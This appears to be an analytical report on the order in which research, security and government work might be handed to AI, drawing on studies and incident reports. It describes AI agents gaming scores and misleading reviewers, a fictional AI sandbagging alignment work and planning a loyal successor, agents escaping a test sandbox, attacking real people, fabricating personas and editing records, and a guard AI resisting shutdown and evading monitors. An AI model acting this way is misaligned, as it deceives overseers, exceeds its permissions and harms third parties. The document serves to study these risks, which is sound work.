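| Time needed to check, as a share of the time to do the work (*c*) | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 500 times faster |
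|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 9 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 50 | 83 |
| 0 | 100 | 500 |

If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, making the AI five times faster hardly speeds up research that has to wait for checks. The company that needs 25 years of research in three months can't get it from the slower AI unless it stops waiting for checks altogether. It could let the research continue and intervene only when somebody finds a problem, as Carlsmith suggests, but it would then be building on results before anyone had inspected them. Research is unusually easy to inspect before use, and AI can do it unusually fast, but a company can't take full advantage of both.

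### Can trusted AI systems build better ones?

An alignment MVP would eventually have to align something more capable than itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines a way to do this in small steps, inspired by the plans of Leike, Carlsmith and Josh Clymer (2025). People start with an AI agent that they have confirmed is not scheming. It helps them align a slightly more capable agent and estimate how likely the new agent is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the new agent joins the research on aligning the next one. The hope is that no agent has to align one that is far beyond its understanding.

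Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research hope that such a chain could correct its own faults. They call the right starting conditions the "Basin of Good Deference". An AI system is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in these respects while avoiding disasters. The first system wouldn't have to be perfect, because each generation would improve on the one before.

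The hope can be put as a formula. Let *e* be how far a generation falls short of what people want. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction *a* of the shortfall it inherited and adds a new error *d*, so that

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *ae*ₙ + *d*.

If *a* is less than 1, the shortfall settles at *d*/(1 − *a*). With a starting shortfall of 1, a new error *d* of 1 each time and *a* at 0.5, the shortfall never exceeds 2. If *a* is 1.2 instead, it passes 200 by the twentieth successor. A system in the basin keeps *a* well below 1, but nobody has measured *a* for any AI system. The formula doesn't fit a scheming system, because such a system would be trying to pass on its aims intact.

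Greenblatt and Stastny feel fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but they worry that it may be very hard to get into. They advise people to defer to AI systems only slightly more capable than the minimum the work requires, because they expect less capable systems to be easier to oversee, less likely to scheme and less able to take over. They think AI systems no more capable than top human experts might still work over 30 times faster than those experts. People would need at least a few months to make deference safe anyway, so it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times faster than they do. If a more capable system is necessary, the first one can spend a long time, by its own standards, working out whether to build it.

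Even this minimum may be dangerously high. Safety research often involves learning from very little data. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best human experts could become far more capable than any of them by training on much more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that safety research doesn't require such efficient learning, but they aren't confident.

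They also expect people to defer to AI on some tasks well before they defer on everything. For example, people might keep making strategic decisions themselves until a later system is good enough to make them.

If all this starts well, they think the AI systems would have a pretty high chance (">90%?") of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as one month. This estimate leaves out most of the danger of handing over research, because it assumes a good start, and their essay mostly assumes that people have dealt with scheming separately. If the chance of a good start were 50% and every bad start ended in failure, the overall chance of success would be about 45%. They think deferring fully to AI in a rush is hugely risky, but probably the best option for people who can't get more time.

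A reader of Jozdien's post was much less hopeful. The reader saw about a 93% chance that people would hand over enough alignment research to make it worth studying how to do so, but only a 14% chance that this would lead to a good future unless humans first solved what the reader considered the obvious alignment problems.

### What automated researchers have done so far

There is now good evidence that AI can do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study carried out largely at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in other models. The faults included deception, power-seeking, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and complying with harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards.

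Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

Each fault had between three and five tests. On each test, the researchers measured how much the training had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these results, so that an agent couldn't do well while neglecting one test. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and 2% on a third has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

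For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people received $150 an hour.

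The contest favored the agents, because they could learn from failed attempts, while each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so some of it was luck. In another comparison, the researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 more. The two sets of runs performed about equally well, which is better evidence that the agents didn't need guidance on problems of this kind.

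In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

This impressive result is the closest the study comes to an AI system aligning its successor. But the score covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. The early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 could write data but not change the training method. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether such improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

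Chen and colleagues found that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Agents also made training data that imitated a test, or tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed their proposals. None of the attempts they caught became a winning method. But Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, also approved the agents' code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. The researchers point out that their agents made little effort to avoid detection, and that an AI system that pursued high scores more aggressively could tamper with the scoring itself.

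### Research that nobody can check

People had chosen tests in advance for every fault in the study. Chen and colleagues think this is one reason the work was comparatively safe to automate. The tests can't show whether a model that behaves well in an experiment would also behave well in charge of a data centre. Somebody has to judge that, and the decision to hand over other functions depends on that judgement being right.

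Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could get this badly wrong even if none of the AI systems were scheming. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. For example, researchers can't safely give an AI system the chance to seize power to see what it does, so they have to study something else, such as its honesty in tests, and decide how much they can infer from it.

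They also have to combine different pieces of evidence, which can go wrong even if each piece is sound. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its new model is scheming. It runs five tests, each of which an honest model would always pass and a schemer would pass one time in ten. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all five has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a schemer. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that would let any schemer pass them all, the chance that the model is scheming is still nearly 5% after five passes. These numbers are invented, but a company could greatly overestimate its safety in this way without making a mistake in any single experiment.

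Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think science usually recovers from bad judgement because later work exposes it. In alignment, people may discover the error only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

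They give several reasons to expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems can also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Many copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers. AI systems already show signs of unreliable reporting on hard tasks. On impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

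Jozdien uses mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, as an example of how a research field can produce a lot of work while making less progress than it appears to. Many people began working on it a few years ago. They could get interesting-looking results by explaining 40% to 60% of some behaviour, although the parts that mattered for safety may have been in the last 1%. The field corrected itself, partly because other researchers objected. If AI multiplied the number of papers by a hundred, there might not be enough people to make such objections.

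Carlsmith's plan to start with experimental work is a partial answer. AI could help researchers find out which methods of checking are reliable, for instance by planting errors in research and seeing which methods catch them. Greenblatt and Stastny also think AI systems with the judgement of thoughtful people in the field would do well enough, even though those people disagree with one another. Bad judgement might make the work several times slower, but AI systems could pursue many approaches at once and settle some disputes by experiment.

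This is a good defence of using AI for alignment research, but it only partly supports handing research over *first*, which relies on research making later handoffs safer. The part of the research that AI can now do well reduces known faults. People would still have to judge whether the improved system should control a power grid or a police force, which is the part they find hardest to check.

### Better alignment research brings faster AI research

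A company would also find it hard to hand over alignment research alone, because the same skills and equipment serve capabilities research too. If Chen and colleagues replaced their alignment tests with tests of programming ability, their agents could use much the same procedure to make models better at programming. Progress on capabilities may be easier to automate, since the feedback is usually quicker and clearer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, because some of the most serious alignment faults may appear only during work that lasts for days.

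Faster progress on capabilities makes every other handoff harder to judge. The illustration in the previous section assumed that people learn over time whether an AI system is trustworthy, but they can do so only if they keep using the same system or a very similar one. Suppose it takes six months to learn whether a system can be trusted to run a tax office, but automated research produces a new model every two months. By the time people know, the system they studied is three generations old. They could keep using it, but competitors and budget officials would press them to replace it.

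This is a serious drawback of handing over research first. It would matter less if people handed over alignment research and held back capability research, but they would have to limit how the AI systems used their computing power and accept that a rival might not do the same.

### When an AI system designs its successor

If an AI system that does research can choose its successor's goals, it may gain power without breaking into a computer or disobeying an order. It may only have to wait for people to hand security and government to that successor as well.

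This is what Agent-4 plans to do in *AI 2027*. By June 2027, a fictional company, OpenBrain, is running 250,000 copies of an earlier system, Agent-3, which write and test code by themselves. Most of the company's staff can no longer contribute usefully, although research would go half as fast with no people at all. In September the company has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. It has also put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity.

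Agent-4 cares about succeeding at its tasks and advancing AI, and treats human wishes as an obstacle. It does most of its work properly, because people would notice if it didn't. But it withholds effort on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and it intends to make the next system, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

Researchers find that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Tools that look for suspicious patterns inside it also raise alarms. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The safety team wants to bring back Agent-3, while others want to keep going with closer monitoring.

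In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo puts the trust handoff at around September 2027 and calls it the "point of no return" in the ending where AI takes over. The AI systems obey human orders for months after that, but only as part of their plan to take over.

But the scenario has another ending, which branches off after September. In that ending, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. So September is not strictly a point of no return, because the company and the government can still decide in October to recall Agent-4. They have noticed the problem and have an older system that could carry on some of the work, but they have not yet agreed on what to do.

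*AI 2027* describes a plausible way for people to lose control through research, but it is a story, so it can't show how likely its events are. It also doesn't show what would happen if a company handed over research alone, since Agent-4 also guards the company's computers. A system that did only research would take longer to gain power in this way, because its successors would have to wait for people to give them other functions, though people who trusted the research would have strong reason to hand those functions over.

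Making a successor loyal is a difficult technical problem for an AI system too, and this might protect people, since a system that couldn't control its successor's aims might well hesitate to build one. *AI 2027* simply assumes that Agent-4 can solve the problem. Carlsmith similarly says that rogue AI systems would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves at some stage. But a system that couldn't solve it would be of limited use as an alignment researcher. As it got better at giving a successor the aims that people want, it could also get better at giving it different ones.

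### Should AI companies automate their own jobs last?

Kokotajlo said it would be much better if AI companies had automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last" (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026). He was mainly worried about a few companies having far more powerful AI than everyone else, and about the public not understanding what those companies had.

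His order would help with recall in some ways, though he wasn't talking about that. While people still did the research, AI would improve more slowly, so what they learned about a system in one office would stay true for longer. Millions of people would see how AI behaved in ordinary work before anyone let it design its successor. The research staff would also keep their skills. On the other hand, by the time companies handed over their own jobs to AI, the rest of the economy might depend on it. Turning off a bad system everywhere would then be much harder than stopping a single laboratory's experiments.

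One reply is that a company can't safely wait if its rivals don't, because a careless company that automated its research would soon overtake a careful one that left research to people, and would build the more powerful AI. Greenblatt and Stastny think that AI systems in charge of safety would probably have to stay at least slightly ahead of hostile or reckless competitors, by advancing faster or slowing them down. They also suggest that it could sometimes be safer to build a system whose alignment is uncertain than to let someone else build powerful AI first.

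Kokotajlo doesn't expect one company to hold back alone. His proposal, which the AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies on an agreement between the United States and China. His order is therefore practical only if people can make and enforce such an agreement. If they can't, outside risk is a strong argument for automating at least some research early.

The two sides partly agree, because Kokotajlo also wants AI to do alignment research. He doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade without AI, but thinks it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years. He objects to letting automated research advance AI at full speed.

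Kokotajlo disagrees with Greenblatt and Stastny about how much time is necessary. He told 80,000 Hours that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, and that it will probably take more than a year. Some faults may stay hidden until it is too late, and researchers may have to stop several times to retrain a system in a different way. Greenblatt and Stastny's one month is less optimistic than it sounds, because it begins after people have handed over to well-aligned systems, which could then find ways to gain more time. Still, they expect those systems to keep AI safe while it rapidly becomes more capable, whereas Kokotajlo would rather slow that progress.

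### Experiments, directions and successors

Research includes jobs that differ a great deal in how easily people could take them back from AI, although those who dispute the order treat research as a single function. The table applies the four conditions for a recall to three of these jobs.

| Job | Would people notice a fault? | Could they agree to act? | Could they still do the work? | Could they enforce the decision? |
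|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Usually, if there are good tests | Probably, since stopping one experiment costs little | Yes, but slowly | Yes, while they control the computers |
| Choosing research directions | Often not | With difficulty, because the evidence would be ambiguous | Less and less, if they stop following the research | Yes, by rejecting the AI's advice |
| Building successors | Perhaps only after the successor is in use | With great difficulty, because the company's lead is at stake | Perhaps, with the help of older models | Only if the successor doesn't already control too much |

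Running experiments is the best candidate for an early handoff. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the operating system kept the agents from seeing the test questions, and a separate program did the scoring. Each attempt began in a new session and trained a small model that nobody depended on. If an agent had misbehaved, the researchers could have deleted the model and lost only half an hour of computing. These precautions would be weaker if the AI systems also administered the computers or wrote the tests.

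The choice of research directions is harder to take back from AI, even though people seem to keep the final say. They can inspect a finished experiment, but not one that was never run because an AI system advised against it. Bowkis and colleagues count steering research among the tasks that are hard for people to supervise.

The 30 runs that started from human ideas don't settle this. They suggest that AI can choose its own methods once people have decided which fault to fix and how to measure success, as they did in the study. If people keep making those decisions, and regularly fund some projects that the AI systems consider a waste of time, they will have a better chance of noticing bad advice, although some of those projects will turn out to be wasted.

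People should be slowest to hand over the job of building successor AIs. Losing human skill matters less in research, because it can pause for a while. The greater danger is that by the time people act, a successor with the wrong aims will already be running the laboratory and advising the government.

A company can hand over this job in smaller pieces. Sonnet 5 wrote training examples, while people decided which model would receive them and whether to use the result. At a minute each, one person could read all 2,400 examples in 40 hours, though reading them might not reveal everything they would teach a model. A company could also keep an older model it has good reason to trust, along with the data and computing power to train a replacement without help from the system it suspects. OpenBrain's safety team wants to use Agent-3 this way, but could do so only if Agent-4, which guards the company's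 computers, could not prevent it.

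## Should defensive security be handed over first?

The main reason to hand over defensive security first is that protection allows more time for everything else. A company can use its lead for alignment research only until it loses that lead. Anyone who steals its best model can immediately erase a three-month advantage, and a serious cyberattack or an engineered epidemic could stop the research altogether.

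Slow research programmes need this protection most. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each month of stealing the model. A three-month programme then has a 73% chance of finishing before a theft, while a year-long one has only a 28% chance. If better security halves the monthly risk, the chances rise to 86% and 54%. Security therefore matters especially to people who, like Kokotajlo, expect alignment to take more than a year.

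Outside attacks have already disrupted governments. Some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The risk from disease is growing too. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone.

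Even a small head start for defence could matter. Cities are much safer if they learn to detect new viruses in waste water a month before it becomes easy to make one than if they learn afterwards. Defence also doesn't depend on an international agreement. A hospital that repairs its software is safer whatever anyone else does, whereas AI companies can't safely leave automating their own work until last unless their rivals do the same.

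Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up protective technologies in particular, such as cleaner indoor air and nasal vaccines that stop infections from spreading. He calls this d/acc, meaning decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration (*A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin, 2025). But he doesn't want a single powerful guardian, and the news site Unchained quotes his criticism of plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best. He thinks accelerating good technology isn't enough to avoid an "irreversible trap", and Bitcoinist reports that he also called for liability rules and regulation. In February 2026, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI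 and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*.

Buterin's argument is a good reason to help many hospitals, companies and towns protect themselves. It is a much weaker reason to have one AI system protect them all, especially if people rarely check its work.

### From finding flaws to striking back

Defensive security includes tasks that require very different kinds of access.

| Task | Access the AI system needs | How it could misuse that access |
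|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | A copy of the software, or permission to test a system | Conceal a flaw, or reveal it to an attacker |
| Proposing repairs | The same, and a way to submit suggestions | Hide a new flaw in a repair |
| Installing repairs unsupervised | The power to change systems in use | Introduce a flaw in many places before anyone looks |
| Controlling who may enter | Control over passwords, permissions and perhaps doors | Admit an intruder, or shut out the owner |
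| Counterattacking | The means to break into other people's computers | Attack anyone it takes for an enemy |

Finding security flaws, proposing repairs and installing those repairs all count as defence, provided the system's owner has agreed to the work. A government that repaired people's home computers without asking would be overriding their will, even if the repairs were useful.

Defence becomes enforcement when an AI system that controls access can lock out the people it works for. If it can cancel an engineer's password against her will, and then her manager's when he objects, it can force them to comply, even if it never attacks anyone outside the organisation. A system that only keeps strangers out does no more than an ordinary lock. Counterattacking is always enforcement, and in extreme cases is hard to distinguish from military action.

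Even finding software flaws can be dangerous, because attackers can use a list of a country's unrepaired flaws. If an AI system finds flaws faster than people can repair them, the list grows and gives more power to anyone who obtains it.

### What can AI do now?

AISI tests how well AI can attack computer networks by using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company. A model that already has some access must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model in May, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* covered a much harder range in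 December.

| Month of report | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
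| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The cyber range Zero Energy has stronger protection than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The figures for Zero Energy leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short.

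These results have important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to the attack. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

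That mistake weakens the result as evidence about attacks, but it also supports using AI in defence. Experts had spent five months on the network, and the NCSC had helped review its security, yet they missed a mistake that the models exploited. A defender would want an AI system to find that kind of mistake before an attacker does.

The tests only required models to break in, not to repair anything, so they don't show how well AI can protect a real organisation. There is some evidence that AI helps defenders find flaws. AISI has used leading models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and it notes that other defenders report significant advances. But AISI has also found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so an AI system that declares a network secure may only have found a way to pass the check.

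### A head start for defenders

One way to favour defence is to let selected defenders use a strong model before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave some technology companies and critical infrastructure providers access to Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws. Kumari describes the project in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

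The head start may be short. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, open models will match it between January and April 2027. AISI thinks open models could reach comparable abilities in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Four to seven months is long enough to repair a popular web browser, but not to replace every hospital's old computers.

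Limiting access to selected users is also hard. Unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Defenders can also lose access. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access. The government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, but a hospital or power company that had replaced its security staff with these models would have struggled to defend itself in the meantime.

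### Should repairs wait for a person?

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to identify and address flaws "within hours, not days". This puts pressure on organisations to let AI install fixes before anyone has reviewed them.

Suppose a review takes *h* hours, and attackers have a small chance *λ* of exploiting the flaw in each of those hours. A breach costs *B*. Without a review, there is a chance *q* of installing a harmful repair that the reviewer would have caught, at a cost of *D*. Skipping the review is better only if, approximately,

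*hλB* > *qD*.

If reviewing a repair takes five hours and the risk of a breach is 2% per hour, waiting for the review adds about a 10% chance of a breach. If one repair in 100 is harmful, it is better to skip the review unless a harmful repair would do more than ten times as much damage as a breach. A half-hour review adds only a 1% chance of a breach, so it is worthwhile if a harmful repair would do more damage than a breach.

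A harmful repair could easily do more than ten times as much damage if the AI system installs it on thousands of computers at once. A scheming system could also wait for the repair that would give it the most power, so its record on ordinary repairs would be weak evidence about *D*. Organisations can partly avoid this choice by making reviews faster, trying each repair on a few machines first, or disconnecting a vulnerable machine while somebody checks the repair, but they can't always disconnect a hospital's patient records for five hours.

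### What agents have done with their access

OpenAI says models as good at cyberattacks as GPT-6 Astra need safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. In 2026, several AI agents took unauthorised action against real outside systems.

In July, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo treated this as a real loss of control that combined behaviours researchers had previously seen separately. Hugging Face used an open-weight model in its defence, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic identified four further incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

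AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge. The agents didn't escape, as AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that they could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

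In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to pressure the project's human maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

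This is encouraging evidence for having people review proposed repairs, because the maintainer did much the same job and the review worked. It is less encouraging about giving AI systems broad access and trusting them to use it only for its original purpose. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI didn't discover it until the 28th, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

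The agents were trying to complete a difficult task and probably weren't trying to gain power. In some runs, a mistake in their instructions suggested that they couldn't complete the task within the rules. AISI also hadn't specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. Clearer instructions might therefore help, as they did to some extent in the shutdown tests.

Later experiments make this less likely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were part of the test. When the researchers edited its summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often, according to The Indian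 Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

Models differ greatly in how often they launch attacks. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the original incident, and the model launched the attack in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies.

In AISI's fully simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI made the limits explicit. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes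 treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. Requests for permission are therefore a poor safeguard unless the system cannot proceed until a person answers.

OpenAI's own evaluations of GPT-6 Astra were more favourable. OpenAI found the model less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results may be right, because they come from different tests. But an organisation that wants AI to defend its systems needs to know how the model will behave on those systems, and a good average elsewhere can't show that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

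One fair objection is that these conditions were unusual. The models had weaker safeguards than public versions, most of their tasks involved attacking something, and they may have behaved differently because they suspected a simulation. But defenders also need models that can investigate attacks, and a model guarding a system often has to decide whether an alarm is an exercise. A model that tends to mistake real people for part of an exercise shouldn't have much power over them.

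### When an AI system guards its own data centre

The company in the first section eventually has its AI systems guard the data centre they run in. Those systems are also among the things that need guarding, so the company has to worry about outside thieves, dishonest employees and the AI systems themselves.

Even a misaligned AI guard could protect well against thieves. It would have its own reasons to prevent a theft, because a thief might retrain it to pursue different aims. The company could therefore learn little from years of excellent protection about whether the guard would accept a recall.

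Suppose the safety team finds evidence of hidden aims in the security AI and decides to shut it down. Engineers arrive unannounced at night, cancel its permissions and start disconnecting machines. This looks much like an insider attack, which the security AI is supposed to stop. A misaligned AI would have a good excuse to resist, and an obedient one might resist by mistake.

Proof that the order is genuine would help, since the models in the *ShutdownMod* tests were generally much more likely to stop when they could verify a request. But if the guard also manages the passwords and keys that people use to prove who they are, it could make a genuine order fail the check. It could also delete or rewrite the records that made the safety team suspicious. Companies can look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade this monitoring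 under adversarial conditions. Most of its evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitor.

The company could give the job to a different AI system instead. Kokotajlo's plan includes independently trained systems that monitor one another, while teams of people keep testing these defences. A separate system wouldn't share all the faults of the one it monitors, but it might still cooperate with it. During AISI's incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

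Whichever system handles security, people would need to keep some controls of their own. These could include copies of the records that the system can't change, their own keys, and a way to cut the power that doesn't depend on the system's computers. They would also need a security team that could protect the building after a shutdown, or they might hesitate to cut the power for fear of thieves.

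### Repairs can be undone more easily than locks

Finding software flaws and proposing repairs are good candidates to hand to AI early, perhaps even before most research. This work helps protect the research, and an AI system needs little power to do it. Reviewers can compare the software before and after a repair, so they have a fair chance of noticing a fault. People should be able to agree to reject a single repair, because they lose little by doing so. If security staff keep reviewing repairs and writing some themselves, they will probably keep the skill to do the work. And as long as they control the machines, they can restore the earlier version of the software.

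Restoring the earlier version brings back the original flaw. If the repair contained a backdoor, someone may already have used it, and removing the repair won't remove the intruder. Unsupervised installation makes this more likely, so organisations should try it first on unimportant machines that they can easily rebuild.

Standing control of access does much worse on all four conditions. The system that decides who gets access may also keep the records of those decisions, so people might not notice abuse. If it locks out an engineer, her colleagues may be unsure whether she or the system is at fault. Attackers won't wait while the company hires and trains new security staff. Finally, the people trying to enforce a recall may need access that the system controls.

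An AI system could instead have temporary control. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, recommends deploying AI in stages, monitoring it live and authorising it repeatedly. For example, an AI guard could block a suspicious account for ten minutes, and the block would then end unless a person renewed it. The timer would have to run on equipment that the guard couldn't alter, and the people who might order a recall would need accounts that the guard couldn't block at all. Otherwise, ten minutes might be long enough for the guard to copy itself elsewhere.

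## Should administration and government be handed over first?

Routine administration seems a sensible place to start. An AI system that issues parking permits doesn't need access to a data centre or any influence over its successor. If it starts behaving strangely, the town can go back to paper forms, and the damage will probably be limited to some unfair fines. But government also includes advising a president before a war and writing the laws on who may switch an AI system off.

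Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. A clerk checks her form and works out her income from her payslips, which is routine processing. Another official decides whether she had a good reason to leave her last home, which is a decision on an individual case. An adviser tells the minister that claims like hers are rising and proposes remedies. Parliament adopts one of them and changes the rules for everybody.

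AI could do any of this work, but the power it gained would depend heavily on the task. Processing usually has a right answer that somebody can check. Deciding a case involves judgement, although the applicant can appeal. An adviser has no formal power but affects what the minister knows. Whoever makes the rules sets the terms for all the other work, including how people may use AI.

### The case for starting in offices

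Most individual mistakes in a government office are small, and people outside the office can correct them. A court can overturn a refusal, and voters can remove the government that bought the software, both without the AI system's cooperation.

Office work also builds up a track record quickly. Suppose officials recheck 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no serious mistakes. If the AI system made such mistakes in one case out of 1,000, the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the agency can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. Nobody can test advice about wars this way, because wars are rare and nobody can observe how the rejected option would have turned out.

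A clean record of processing permits is evidence of an AI's competence but not of its trustworthiness, since a scheming AI would process them honestly too. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would affect 1,000 of every million people.

A government that doesn't use AI may also be unable to oversee the companies that do. Lizka Vaintrob of the research organisation Forethought argued this about the United States in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), which reported that private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public ones. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were especially far behind. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had since accelerated but a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it.

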